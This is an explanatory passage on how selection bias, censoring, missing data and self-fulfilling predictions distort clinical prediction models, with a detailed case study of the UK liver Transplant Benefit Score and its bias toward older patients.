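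### Outcomes known only for selected patients

Cooper and colleagues' records had another weakness. The model was supposed to help choose between hospital and home, but the records included only hospital patients. The Montefiore ventilator records had the same weakness.

Transplant registries contain both treated and untreated people, but surgeons chose whom to treat. Suppose 100 liver candidates over 70 have identical registry records, but 20 are robust and 80 are frail, a difference the registry doesn't record. With a transplant, 80% of the robust and 50% of the frail would survive five years. Without one, 30% and 10% would. Surgeons can see who is frail and operate only on the 20 robust candidates.

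The registry then shows 80% survival among those who had a transplant and 10% among those who didn't, an apparent gain of 70 percentage points. If surgeons had operated on all 100, 56% would have survived, and if they had operated on none, 14% would have, so the true average gain is 42 points. The registry comparison overstates survival with a transplant by 24 points and understates survival without one by 4, and both errors inflate the apparent gain. A service that relied on the 70-point estimate would start offering livers to frail patients in their seventies and get much poorer results than it expected.

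### When a transplant ends the record

To predict survival without a transplant, researchers follow people on the waiting list, but they can no longer observe that outcome once a patient receives an organ. This is an example of censoring, in which a patient's later outcome is unknown because follow-up ended or another event intervened. Standard survival methods can handle censoring if the censored patients had the same prospects as those who remain. Liver allocation violates this assumption because transplant services deliberately give livers to people who are about to die, leaving healthier patients on the list.

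Suppose 100 people are waiting for a transplant. Fifty are very ill and have a 60% chance of dying within 90 days without one, and the other 50 have a 10% chance. Surgeons immediately transplant 40 of the very ill. Of the ten very ill patients still waiting, six die, as do five of the less ill. An analyst who counts only the 60 people left on the list finds 11 deaths, or 18%. Without any transplants, 35 of the original 100 would have died.

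Inverse probability of censoring weighting corrects for this by giving extra weight to similar patients who are still waiting, much as the second US heart score does. Only one in five of the very ill is still waiting, so each of them counts five times. The six deaths among them become 30, and adding the other five deaths gives 35, the right answer. The correction works here because the analyst knows who was very ill. If surgeons had picked patients for a reason that nobody recorded, the weights would be wrong. If they had given transplants to all 50 of the very ill, no similar patients would still be waiting, so the method could not be used.

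Goudsmit, Tushuizen and colleagues (2023), in *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, used this method on US candidates listed between 2010 and April 2019. Earlier studies of benefit had predicted survival from patients' condition when they first joined the list, on average six to eight months before they accept a liver. Goudsmit and colleagues instead divided the waiting list into two-week intervals and estimated how long patients would live without a transplant from each interval onwards, which produced a table of nearly 23 million rows. MELD mattered more in the weighted model than in the unweighted one, as would be expected if the sickest patients had been dropping out of the data.

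Their model of survival on the waiting list had an AUC of 0.86 at five years. Their model of survival after a transplant reached only 0.62, although its predicted risks closely matched the observed ones on average. The data are therefore a much better guide to who will die without a liver than to who will do well with one. As a result, ranking by benefit puts many patients in nearly the same order as ranking by urgency. Over five years, the average effect of a transplant for recipients without liver cancer ranged from a gain of 3.38 years of life at MELD scores of 35 to 40 to a loss of 0.12 years at scores of 6 to 9.

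Testing such a score is harder than building it. *Optimizing Liver Transplant Allocation for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (Liu, Neckermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for candidates with liver cancer that uses only the MELD score, the size and number of tumours, and a blood protein that rises with some liver cancers. The formula explained 87% of the variation in benefit among 15,283 candidates set aside for validation, and the paper concludes that it predicts benefit accurately.

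But nobody has measured a patient's benefit. Liu and colleagues checked their formula against the difference between two predicted survival curves, which came from a model that uses the same measurements as the formula. The 87% shows that the short formula can reproduce the longer model's results. If the longer model overestimated how long people with large tumours live after a transplant, the short formula would repeat the mistake and the agreement would be just as close.

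### Gaps, false zeros and small numbers

Some failures come from how data were recorded. In the pneumonia records that Caruana and colleagues studied, 91% of patients were listed with a heart rate of zero, and none had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Staff had entered the zero, or the database had supplied it, when the rate seemed normal or nobody had measured it.

Missing test results can help a model predict risk. Patients with no result for blood urea, a test of kidney function, had a lower risk of death, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. A missing result therefore gives the model indirect information about the doctor's impression of the patient. This stops working if the hospital starts testing everyone on arrival, because healthy patients then have results too.

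Deaths missing from the records distort estimates of a transplant's benefit. Of the 30,565 candidates whom Liu and colleagues studied, 8,249 left the waiting list because they died, became too ill or had a tumour that grew beyond the limits for a transplant. The researchers used US Social Security data to find out when people died after leaving the list. Without that link, a man who came off the list in June and died at home in August would count as alive when last seen. Survival without a transplant would then look longer than it is, and the benefit of a transplant would look smaller.

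Small samples are a particular danger for rare conditions. If a hospital has treated ten patients with a rare condition and all ten died, a model may put the chance of survival near zero. But if the true chance were 26%, ten deaths in a row would happen about one time in 20. A rule that refuses treatment below a 10% chance of survival would exclude the eleventh patient, even though ten cases are too few to distinguish a 2% chance from a 20% chance.

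Researchers made many of these mistakes at once early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) is a review that was updated as new models appeared. Its final version, from July 2022, covers 381 new prognostic models and 225 tests of existing ones on other patients, all published by February 2021. The reviewers rated 545 of these 606 (90%) at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk.

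The most common fault was too few patients, which affected 67% of the models. The median sample for building a model was 414 people, 74 of whom had the outcome. Researchers evaluated the performance of 56% of the models incompletely or with the wrong statistics, and they plotted calibration for only about a quarter. They mishandled missing values in nearly half. A quarter of the models failed only because of the statistical analysis, so their developers could have avoided the problem with the data they already had.

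Some teams also left out patients who had neither died nor recovered when the study ended. For example, a two-week study of 100 patients might end with 20 dead, 30 sent home and 50 still in hospital. Leaving out those 50 gives a death rate of 40%, but if ten of them later die, the real rate is 30%.

Despite all this, about four in ten of the new models were available in a form that doctors could use, such as a web calculator. Wynants and colleagues identified eight models as promising, but warned that even these needed care because new variants, vaccination and better treatment had since changed the risks. Such changes mainly harm calibration, and the order of patients from low to high risk may hold up better. A rule that only ranks people may therefore be less affected than a fixed cut-off or a benefit score, which both depend on calibration.

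A low risk of bias means only that a model's reported accuracy is probably right. The best COVID-19 models predicted how patients fared under the care they received, not who would gain most from a ventilator.

Changing treatments make long-term survival hard to predict. To know how many patients live five years, researchers need patients treated at least five years ago, with the techniques and drugs of that time. Recent patients received current care, but researchers have not followed them for long. Refitting a model every year or two keeps it up to date, but the new records then include patients whose treatment depended on the model's earlier predictions.

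### Predictions that make themselves true

Suppose 100 patients each have a 30% chance of recovery if treated. Their doctors are pessimistic and withdraw care from 80, all of whom die. Of the other 20, six recover. The records show that 94% died, although only 70% would have died if all had been treated. A model that gives each patient a 6% chance of recovery matches those records. An accurate model would predict 30 recoveries, so anyone who checked it against the records would reject it.

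This is a self-fulfilling prediction, a forecast that comes true because of the care decision it leads to. Here doctors made the forecast first, and a model trained on the records would turn it into a rule. If the hospital then stopped treating anyone with less than a 10% chance of recovery, all of the next 100 patients would die, and the next version of the model would predict no recoveries.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical case of such a spiral for ECMO in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. A model gives people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital offers ECMO only above 10%. These patients go without it and die. When the hospital updates the model, the predicted chance for such patients falls to zero. Better ECMO machines might meanwhile have saved some of them, but the hospital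 doesn't find out because none of them receive ECMO.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that routine checks of accuracy can miss a harmful model. In their example, a cancer centre has been giving radiotherapy to all its dying patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and restricts treatment to patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre withdraws treatment from the people it was helping.

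In an invented example, a centre has 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast tumours. Of the patients with slow tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast tumours, 40 survive six months with it and 20 without it. While the centre treats everyone, the model's AUC is 0.60, counting ties as half. When the centre stops treating patients with fast tumours, 20 more people die within six months and the AUC rises to 0.71. It rises because the new policy has widened the gap in survival between the two groups.

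The example also applies to a shortage. If the centre had only enough radiotherapy for 100 people, treating the slow tumours would leave 80 survivors and treating the fast ones would leave 100. Picking the patients with the best prognosis is ranking by utility, and it scores well on AUC even when ranking by benefit would save more lives.

van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUC means in each situation. The answer depends on how the hospital treated people before the model arrived and on whom it treats afterwards.

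| Whom staff treat under the model | Care before the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one treated | Harm | Benefit |

The last row covers a familiar kind of success, in which a model warns that a patient with an infection is about to go into shock, staff give fluids, and the shock never comes. The warning then looks like a false alarm in the statistics. In an earlier version of the paper, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) suggest that this could offer a new way to interpret results such as the low AUC that outside researchers found for a widely used sepsis tool. A hospital that dropped every model whose AUC fell would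 sometimes drop models that were saving lives.

Calibration is more revealing. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20% did, a gap that an alert statistician would notice. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only where that didn't affect outcomes. Poor calibration after the launch is therefore a sign that the model affected outcomes, for better or worse. The usual response is to refit the model so that it predicts 20%, which removes the sign but leaves the treatment policy in place.

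The proofs cover a simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic and doctors treated either everybody or nobody before it was introduced. Real doctors treat some patients and not others, and a hospital whose earlier practice was mixed can't use the table to work out which row applies to it. The simple case is still enough to prove that good accuracy after launch doesn't guarantee safety.

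### Life support after cardiac arrest

The best evidence on self-fulfilling predictions comes from people in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Most of those who die in hospital die after doctors and families stop life support because they expect severe brain damage. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes a hypothetical patient, Hans, aged 62, whose test results are bad and whose family agrees to stop life support. The decision may be reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will ever know, so the doctors can't learn from the mistake.

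Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how often this happens. They studied 2,391 comatose patients treated at a Pittsburgh centre between 2010 and 2022. 620 woke up and left hospital alive, while 340 either met the criteria for brain death or left hospital still unresponsive. The other 1,431 died before it was clear whether they might have recovered with full support. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because of the expected brain damage. The remaining 564 had died of organ failure or another arrest, some perhaps after doctors had decided against further treatment.

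Three or four specialists from a panel of 38 reviewed each of the 1,431 cases and estimated the patient's chance of recovery had care continued. In 64% of cases, at least one reviewer put it at 1% or more. That is a low threshold, and the more people review a case, the more likely it is that at least one will reach it. All the reviewers put the chance at 1% or more in 16% of cases. At least one saw a 10% chance in 14% of cases, and all of them did in 18 cases. By these estimates, most of the patients would have died even if care had continued, but a minority had a real chance of recovery.

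Those figures may be unreliable, because the experts knew that the patients had died and had trained in hospitals where doctors withdraw support from people with bad test results. When the researchers slipped in 30 cases of patients who had recovered, the experts recognised their good prospects, but no such check is possible for the patients who died. Without expert opinion, the records show only that between 26% and 86% of the 2,391 patients could have had a good outcome, depending on whether none or all of the 1,431 would have recovered, and that range is too wide to help a family.

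Evidence from hospitals that keep patients on support is firmer and more reassuring. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 people in Germany who were still comatose three days after their arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw support for at least four weeks. A year later, 33 had recovered well enough to walk unaided or nearly so. By the end of the second week, 16 patients had at least two bad results among four kinds of test (eye reflexes, brain waves, nerve signals and a blood marker of brain damage), and none of them recovered. Goetze and colleagues also cite larger groups in South Korea and Italy, where withdrawal was rare or absent and no patient with a pair of bad results recovered.

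*Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports that some patients stayed on support despite poor results, and that long-term follow-up found no unexpected late recovery among them.

But even if 17% of such patients could recover, a group of only 16 would have no recoveries about one time in 20. The German study also left out 39 patients from whom doctors withdrew support early. Their results were as bad as those of the patients who did poorly under continued care, or worse. This suggests, but does not prove, that few of them would have recovered.

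Timing matters most, because the tests became reliable about a week after many of the decisions to withdraw support had been made. In the first week, eye reflexes were absent in five of 29 patients who later recovered, and brain waves looked very bad in two of 19. One patient who recovered had two bad results that week. In Pittsburgh, when doctors withdrew support because they expected brain damage, they did so at a median of 76 hours after the arrest, and within 37 hours in a quarter of those cases.

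Patients with unclear results are probably in the most danger. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, a review of one hospital's past cases, found that doctors limited treatment early in about a third of patients with an indeterminate prognosis. A model trained on such records would learn that uncertain cases usually end in death.

### What better methods can and cannot repair

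One proposal is to give less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have shaped. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests this for models used to judge whether treatment is pointless, but acknowledges that it would leave less data to learn from. A worse drawback is that doctors withdraw care mainly from the sickest, so leaving those patients out makes the whole group look healthier than it is. The waiting-list example had this error before the weights corrected it. In the example of the 100 patients, ignoring the 80 would have given the right answer, 30%, but only because all 100 had the same chance to begin with.

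Causal methods try to model the treatment as well as the outcome. Balcarcel and colleagues describe "prediction under intervention", which estimates what would happen to a patient under a stated course of treatment. In one version, researchers fit a survival model that includes the treatment, then use it to predict each patient's survival with and without it. Another version weights patients by how unusual their treatment was, as in the waiting-list example.

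All these methods assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. In the liver example, frailty wasn't recorded, so no calculation could correct the apparent 70-point gain for candidates over 70 to the true 42. Recording it would solve only part of the problem, because surgeons in that example never operated on a frail patient, and the records would still not show how frail patients do with a new liver.

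Target-trial emulation helps researchers avoid errors caused by their own study design. They describe the randomised trial they would ideally have run, including who could enter, which treatments it would compare and when follow-up would start, and then choose records to match. The starting time is easy to get wrong. Liver recipients in Liu and colleagues' data waited a median of 6.9 months, and all of them had to survive until the organ came. An analysis that counts survival from the day of listing and compares people who did and didn't receive a transplant wrongly attributes to the transplant the months recipients lived before it. Goudsmit and colleagues avoid this by starting a new comparison every two weeks among people who are alive and waiting on that date. Even with the right starting time, however, target-trial emulation can't make doctors' past choices random.

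Continuing life support for longer produces outcomes that records otherwise lack, and clinical trials now require this to some extent. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the protocol of a trial of temperature control after cardiac arrest, forbids doctors to withdraw support because they expect a poor outcome until a formal assessment 72 hours after the patient joins the trial. It allows exceptions for an advance directive, an advanced illness or irreversible failure of several organs. On the German figures, 72 hours is still early. Waiting two or four weeks would give better data, but it would fill beds and prolong intensive care for people who will mostly die, some of whom would not have wanted it. Families must also be free to refuse, and if those who refuse differ from those who agree, the data will again have selection bias.

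Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to randomise care just to collect better data. But in a shortage, when two patients need the same ventilator, one will go without in any case, and if staff have no good reason to prefer either, a draw wrongs neither. Pittsburgh's crisis policy already settles its last ties by a draw. If hospitals recorded every draw and what happened to both patients, they would gradually build up a randomised trial.

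Such a trial would be slow. About 350 patients in each group are enough to detect that a treatment raises survival from 60% to 70%. But ranking patients requires showing that one kind of patient gains more than another, and detecting a ten-point difference in gain takes roughly four times as many patients in total. The draws would also include only patients whom the rule already treats as nearly equal. A patient who loses one draw for a liver may receive one the next month, so the comparison would measure the effect of waiting for a transplant rather than of never having one.

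Linking hospital and transplant records to death registers is relatively cheap, and every benefit score should use the linked data. The link adds deaths missing from the original records, but it can't show how long a patient would have lived with the treatment they didn't receive.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Nobody can observe how much one patient benefits, but researchers can test predictions of benefit by comparing groups. Suppose a score predicts that one set of liver candidates would gain four years from a transplant and another set two. If chance decided who in each set received the next suitable liver, recipients should outlive the others by about twice as much in the first set as in the second, after allowing for later transplants. If the two differences were the same, the score should not be used to rank those patients by benefit, however high its AUC.

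A transplant service could also test the whole rule at once by introducing it region by region in random order. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend such trials but warn that they are expensive and can take so long that the model is out of date by the end. The comparison would have to include everyone who had joined the list, whether they were still waiting, had left it or had received an organ. If people in regions with the new rule lived longer in total, that would justify using it even though no individual prediction could be checked.

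Estimating who would benefit from a ventilator is easier if nearly everyone who needs one would die without it, because records of ventilated patients then supply almost all the evidence. This assumption is weakest for moderately ill patients who might survive with only an oxygen mask. Hospitals could learn about such patients by tracking those who decline a ventilator or whose doctors delay using one.

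Withdrawing life support on the basis of a prediction requires the strongest evidence, because if the prediction is wrong, the patient dies anyway and the error goes unseen. To be reasonably sure that fewer than one in 100 patients with a given set of bad results could recover, researchers would need about 300 such patients who stayed on full support, with no recoveries among them. Until a model has passed a test of that size, its forecasts of death partly reflect earlier doctors' decisions to withdraw support.

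## How five-year survival data shaped the UK liver score

Since 20 March 2018, the United Kingdom has used the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) to offer livers to most adults on its waiting list in order of expected benefit. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues call this the first such scheme they know of. Calculating the score requires predicting how long each patient would live without a transplant.

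NHS Blood and Transplant set up a working group in November 2013 to find the rule that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day patients joined it. A year later, the group recommended ranking patients by benefit. Statisticians developed the models in 2014, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2020). The service did not update them until October 2022, so the scheme spent its first four and a half years ranking patients using data on people who had joined the list between 2006 and 2012.

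### The livers that the score allocates

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists the order of offers for a liver from a brain-dead adult. Super-urgent patients, who will not live long without a transplant, come first. Several small groups follow, including children with a rare liver cancer and people who also need a heart, lungs or intestine. If the donor was under 45 and met other criteria, surgeons can split the liver so that a child or small adult receives part of it.

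If the liver is still available, a computer chooses between two lists at random. It has a 90% chance of choosing the TBS list, which covers chronic liver disease and liver cancer. Otherwise it chooses the list for variant syndromes, such as unbearable itching, whose severity blood tests don't capture. Patients on that list receive offers in order of waiting time. On the TBS list, the computer scores everyone with a suitable blood group and a weight within 20 kg of the donor's. The service first offers the liver to the patient with the highest score.

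Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, known as donors after circulatory death, are allocated differently. The service offers each one to the transplant centre for that area, and the doctors there choose the patient. According to the policy, these livers are about twice as likely to fail.

The score therefore decides only a minority of cases. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports 6,623 transplants from deceased donors in the scheme's first seven and a half years. The TBS selected the recipients of 2,389 of these livers, a little over a third of the total. That count excludes the first wave of COVID-19, when the service suspended the ranking.

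### From two survival curves to one score

The first version of the score used 21 facts about the recipient and seven about the donor, as Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues note. The 2025 policy lists 16 about the recipient and six about the donor. The recipient facts include age, type of liver disease, blood results and kidney support, plus the size and number of tumours for people with liver cancer. The donor facts include age, cause of death and diabetes.

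NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) describes the two models that use these facts. M1 predicts how long a patient would survive on the waiting list, counting removal from the list because of worsening health as a death. M2 predicts the time from transplant of the offered liver until the patient dies or the liver fails. Each model has separate versions for patients with and without liver cancer.

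Both are Cox models, a standard type of survival regression. A Cox model starts from a baseline curve, S₀(t), which gives the share of reference patients still alive at time t. It adjusts that curve by a hazard ratio (HR), the patient's risk relative to theirs:

S(t) = S₀(t)^HR

If 90% of reference patients survive a year, a patient at twice their risk has a 0.9², or 81%, chance of surviving it. Adding up a patient's chance of being alive on each day of the next five years gives their expected days of life in that period, at most about 1,826. The TBS is the expected days with the transplant minus the expected days without it, and it excludes any life gained after the fifth year. A patient with 1,600 expected days with the transplant and 500 without it scores 1,100.

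The designers chose five years because, in words quoted by Narayanan and colleagues, "data were readily available" for that period but not for a longer one. The dates support this explanation. Statisticians extracted the records for M2 in July 2014, so only patients who had received a liver by July 2009 could have had five years of follow-up. The explanation was weaker by the 2022 revision, which used transplant records extracted in April 2021. By then, patients who had received a liver before April 2011 could have had ten years of follow-up.

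Five-year survival without a transplant is harder to estimate. Few patients are still waiting after two years, so the registry contains little evidence about years three to five. For the revision, statisticians consulted other registries and drew baseline curves that they considered clinically realistic. They also weighted the records to correct for censoring by transplant, but weighting can't supply outcomes for years in which hardly anyone was waiting. The later part of the M1 curve therefore depends heavily on expert judgment.

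### Why older patients score higher

Researchers examined the effect of age by applying the TBS to records from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh, combined with synthetic data. The records covered 1,808 patients ill enough to qualify for the UK list. Patients aged 60 or over and those aged 25 to 49 had equally severe liver disease, with a median UKELD score of 56 in both groups, but their predicted survival was very different.

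| Median prediction over five years | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Difference between these medians | 712 | 1,336 |
| Median TBS | 706 | 1,317 |

The last two rows differ slightly because the median of individual differences is not always the same as the difference between the medians. The groups' scores overlapped little. About three-quarters of the younger patients scored below 1,095, while about three-quarters of the older patients scored above 1,116.

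M1 accounts for 598 days of the older group's 624-day lead, because this group has shorter predicted survival without a transplant. The other 26 days come from longer predicted survival with one. Narayanan and colleagues point out that most groups of recipients have about 4.5 years of expected survival within the five-year limit, so M2 has little effect on the order. Since nearly everyone gets about 1,600 days with a transplant, a score meant to measure benefit mostly ranks people by how soon they are expected to die without one.

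Part of the age effect may be correct. A 65-year-old may well die sooner than a 35-year-old with the same blood results, and a rule based on urgency should then put the older patient first. But a threefold difference in predicted survival is large for groups with equally severe disease. The researchers warn that limited follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may make the predictions inaccurate.

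Age affected the score so much that some older patients could be likely to get an offer with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the transplant list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. The US and Eurotransplant systems did not rank patients by age.

### What a longer horizon would change

Two invented patients show how the limit can reverse the order. Suppose we knew exactly how long each would live.

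| Illustrative patient | Without a transplant | With a transplant | Lifetime gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 35 | 3 years | 25 years | 22 years | 2 years |
| Aged 65 | 1 year | 12 years | 11 years | 4 years |

With the five-year limit, the liver goes to the older patient instead of the younger one, who gains twice as much and would get it if there were no limit. A ten-year limit would not change the order, because the older patient would gain 9 years and the younger one 7. In this example the younger patient moves ahead only when the limit exceeds 14 years, so a few more years of follow-up might not solve the problem.

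In the Edinburgh figures, the younger group would overtake the older one if its average gain after year five were at least 1.7 years greater. That seems likely for people decades younger. Many recipients live well beyond the five-year limit. In data from OPTN/SRTR, the US transplant network and its research registry, about 80% of recipients are alive after five years and 64% after ten.

A longer horizon could also weaken the link between benefit and urgency. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares life expectancy with and without a transplant. Recipients gained 5.7 years at MELD scores of 6 to 14 and 5.85 years at scores of 30 to 40. When Goudsmit and colleagues measured benefit over only five years, they found a slight loss at the lowest scores and a gain of more than three years at the highest.

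The lifetime estimates should be read cautiously, because they compare people whom surgeons chose for a transplant with people who never had one. They also put life expectancy without a transplant at 3.86 years for patients with MELD scores of 30 to 40, which is implausibly long for people so ill. Removing the five-year limit would let the score count later survival, but only by relying on long-range forecasts. It would also lower the priority of anyone with a shorter life expectancy for reasons other than liver disease.

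### Cancer patients who looked safer

The first version of the score also wrongly predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without it. Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers a patient's score. For most of the scheme's first three years, patients with liver cancer rarely received a liver through the TBS.

Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the cause was the use of separate models for patients with and without cancer, and suggest that the cancer patients may have been younger or otherwise healthier. The 2021 methods paper shows that the cancer patients were older, with a median age of 58 compared with 53. But their livers worked better, with a median bilirubin of 21 µmol/l compared with 57, and more of them were outpatients (96% compared with 83%). The M1 cancer model was based on only 660 patients,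 because the registry did not have full tumour data before 2009.

A technical choice probably made the error worse. Each model included the year a patient joined the list, and the computer treated every new patient as if they had joined in the earliest year. For patients without cancer, that year was 2006, which had the highest estimated risk. The estimate for 2012 was a third lower. For patients with cancer, the earliest year was 2009, which had a much lower estimated risk than the next two years. The estimate for 2011 was about 2.6 times as high as for 2009, although the confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 6.0.

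The choice of year made patients without cancer seem at higher risk than later records implied, and probably made those with cancer seem at lower risk. The statisticians discovered how much the year mattered when an attempt to update the score gave what NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) calls "unexpected results".

The revised M1 used registrations up to 2016 and treated new patients as if they had joined the list in the latest group of years, 2013 to 2016. The statisticians kept only inputs that were statistically significant in their analysis, which simplified the score but did not ensure that every remaining input had a plausible effect. For example, among patients without cancer, the revised model estimated that inpatients had about half the risk of dying on the list of otherwise similar outpatients. The original had estimated almost the same risk for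 both.

Perhaps inpatients often received livers quickly, so the records contained little about what would have happened to them otherwise. The service set the effect of inpatient status to zero in May 2023, seven months after the revision took effect.

Supporters of ranking argue that people can find and correct a consistent error in a published formula. They did so here, but too slowly to help patients who needed a liver before the correction. In November 2019, the service's liver advisers agreed to set up a working group after the monitoring committee raised concerns about the low number of offers to cancer patients. The group compared 14 simulations, and the new estimates took effect on 4 October 2022.

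### A warning in 2015 and a patient's discovery

A patient group without access to the formula had seen the problem with age much earlier. In 2015 it told officials that a five-year limit "diminishes the benefits for younger patients". It pointed out that a younger person who dies usually loses more years of life, and that a long wait can disrupt a career or plans for a family. Children and small adults already had priority for small livers, but other young adults would have to compete with everyone else.

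The service launched the scheme with the limit in place and kept it in the 2022 revision. Narayanan and colleagues could not determine why. They note that the developers discussed the limit in a 2024 paper without mentioning that it lowered younger patients' priority. Public descriptions of the score focused on its inputs, and readers could not have identified the problem from those.

Sarah Meredith, the 31-year-old who was told she would not understand the score, had several genetic conditions, including cystic fibrosis. She learned by accident that the TBS would determine her place in the queue, and found that her liver doctors knew little about it. She eventually came across an online calculator built by a team under Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist. She could use it to see how age affected the score without understanding the equations.

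The Financial Times reported her case in November 2023. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that in the previous three financial years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the TBS, and another 285 by other routes.

Those figures disprove the claim that the score excluded every younger patient. The 133 recipients amount to about 44 a year, or roughly one in seven of the people who receive a liver through the TBS. People under 40 probably make up less than a quarter of the list, since a quarter of the patients without cancer in the M1 data were 44 or younger, and those with cancer were generally older. The count does not show how ill the younger recipients became or how long they waited before they were offered a liver. More than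 two-thirds of the 418 received a liver by a route that did not use the score.

### How much of the improvement came from the score

The scheme seems to have saved lives. Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years and patients lived longer from the day they joined the list. Survival after a transplant did not get worse. As more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones, death rates on the list also became equal across the age range. Anyone who thinks every death on the list matters equally can reasonably count that equal rate as a success.

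But the service introduced national sharing on the same day as the score. Until then it had offered each liver from a brain-dead donor to the local transplant centre, according to *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, and centres usually chose the patient with the greatest need. National sharing can save lives even if the measure of need stays the same.

Suppose the north and the south each have one liver. Two patients in the north will die within a month without a transplant, and two in the south could wait a year. If each region keeps its own liver, one of the northern patients dies. If both livers go to the patients in greatest need nationally, both northern patients live because the southern liver goes north.

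Before the launch, statisticians simulated allocation by M1 alone, by M2 alone and by the TBS, compared the results with what had happened in practice, and judged the TBS best. Comparing the TBS with the old regional practice shows the combined effect of national sharing and the new score. To separate the two, researchers could replay the same livers and patients on a single national list, once with UKELD, once with M1 and once with the TBS. Comparing the UKELD and M1 runs would show what M1 adds to a simple blood-test formula, and comparing the M1 and TBS runs would show what M2 adds to M1.

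Narayanan and colleagues suspect that deaths fell because of national sharing, a better measure of need (M1), or both. The Edinburgh figures support this, because the model of survival after transplant hardly changes the order of patients and so can't have prevented many deaths. The figures don't separate the effect of M1 from that of sharing.

### Results after ninety months

Hann and Neuberger explain that UK policy is to judge an offering scheme by survival from the day patients join the list, which counts deaths on the waiting list as well as deaths after surgery. The October 2025 monitoring report shows less favourable results than the first two years did.

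| Outcome for adults on the non-emergency list | Before the scheme | Yearly range since |
|---|---|---|
| Died or became too ill within one year of joining | 10–11% | 6–12% |
| Died or became too ill within two years of joining | 12–14% | 9–14% |

The one-year figure was therefore worse in at least one year since the launch than it was before the launch. The share who received a transplant within a year ranged from 59% to 74%, and was 61% for those who joined in 2023/24. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

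The score may not be responsible for the weaker results. The period includes the pandemic, and fewer organs have become available since. In a letter to a coroner about a child who had died waiting for a super-urgent liver, NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) reported that the pool of potential donors in 2024–25 was 18% smaller than before the pandemic, and that the family consent rate had fallen from 68% to 59%. Donors after circulatory death, whose livers are allocated without the TBS, supplied 26% of liver transplants in the score's first ninety months, compared with 19% in the year before.

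The service warns that reporting delays may have left some records out of the monitoring data. Its transplant form also doesn't record machine perfusion, in which a pump sends fluid through the liver outside the body. Cold storage times seemed to differ significantly after the scheme began, but those figures may include time on a pump. If perfusion improves the results from some livers, a future version of M2 will be less accurate without that information.

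The TBS predicts survival over five years, but the monitoring follows patients for only up to two years after they join the list and one year after a transplant. The first patients reached five years in March 2023, so researchers could now compare their survival after a transplant with the original predictions.

A software change can also disrupt a ranking even when its statistics are sound. In September 2019, when the service introduced new kidney and pancreas schemes, an untested change to the liver software affected how many patients appeared in the ranking. Staff removed the change after eight days.

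### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review of whether to keep or change the scheme. The British Liver Trust, a charity, said the recommendations would go to the service's medical director and senior management team. Seven patient groups made a joint submission in April 2025, published as PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They asked the service to submit the calculation for peer review, explain how much weight each factor has, and reconsider the role of age. They also asked whether the 2022 revision had helped people with cancer.

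Their other main concern was quality of life. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease that scars the bile ducts and often begins in a person's twenties or thirties. One patient in the submission, who was 39 at transplant, had waited more than three years and become too ill to work or do much except sleep on the sofa. M1 counts every day survived the same, regardless of the patient's quality of life, so a patient likely to stay alive in that condition gets a lower score than one likely to die.

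The service presented draft recommendations in September 2025 at webinars announced in PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025). *NLOS*, the charity's response, describes the main proposals. The new score should not include age as an unadjusted variable, and the service should rank patients by need, measured by UKELD, quality of life and other clinical factors. The service should also provide a tool for calculating scores, introduce an appeals process immediately, and bring cancer and variant syndromes into a single system, with standard extra points for some diagnoses.

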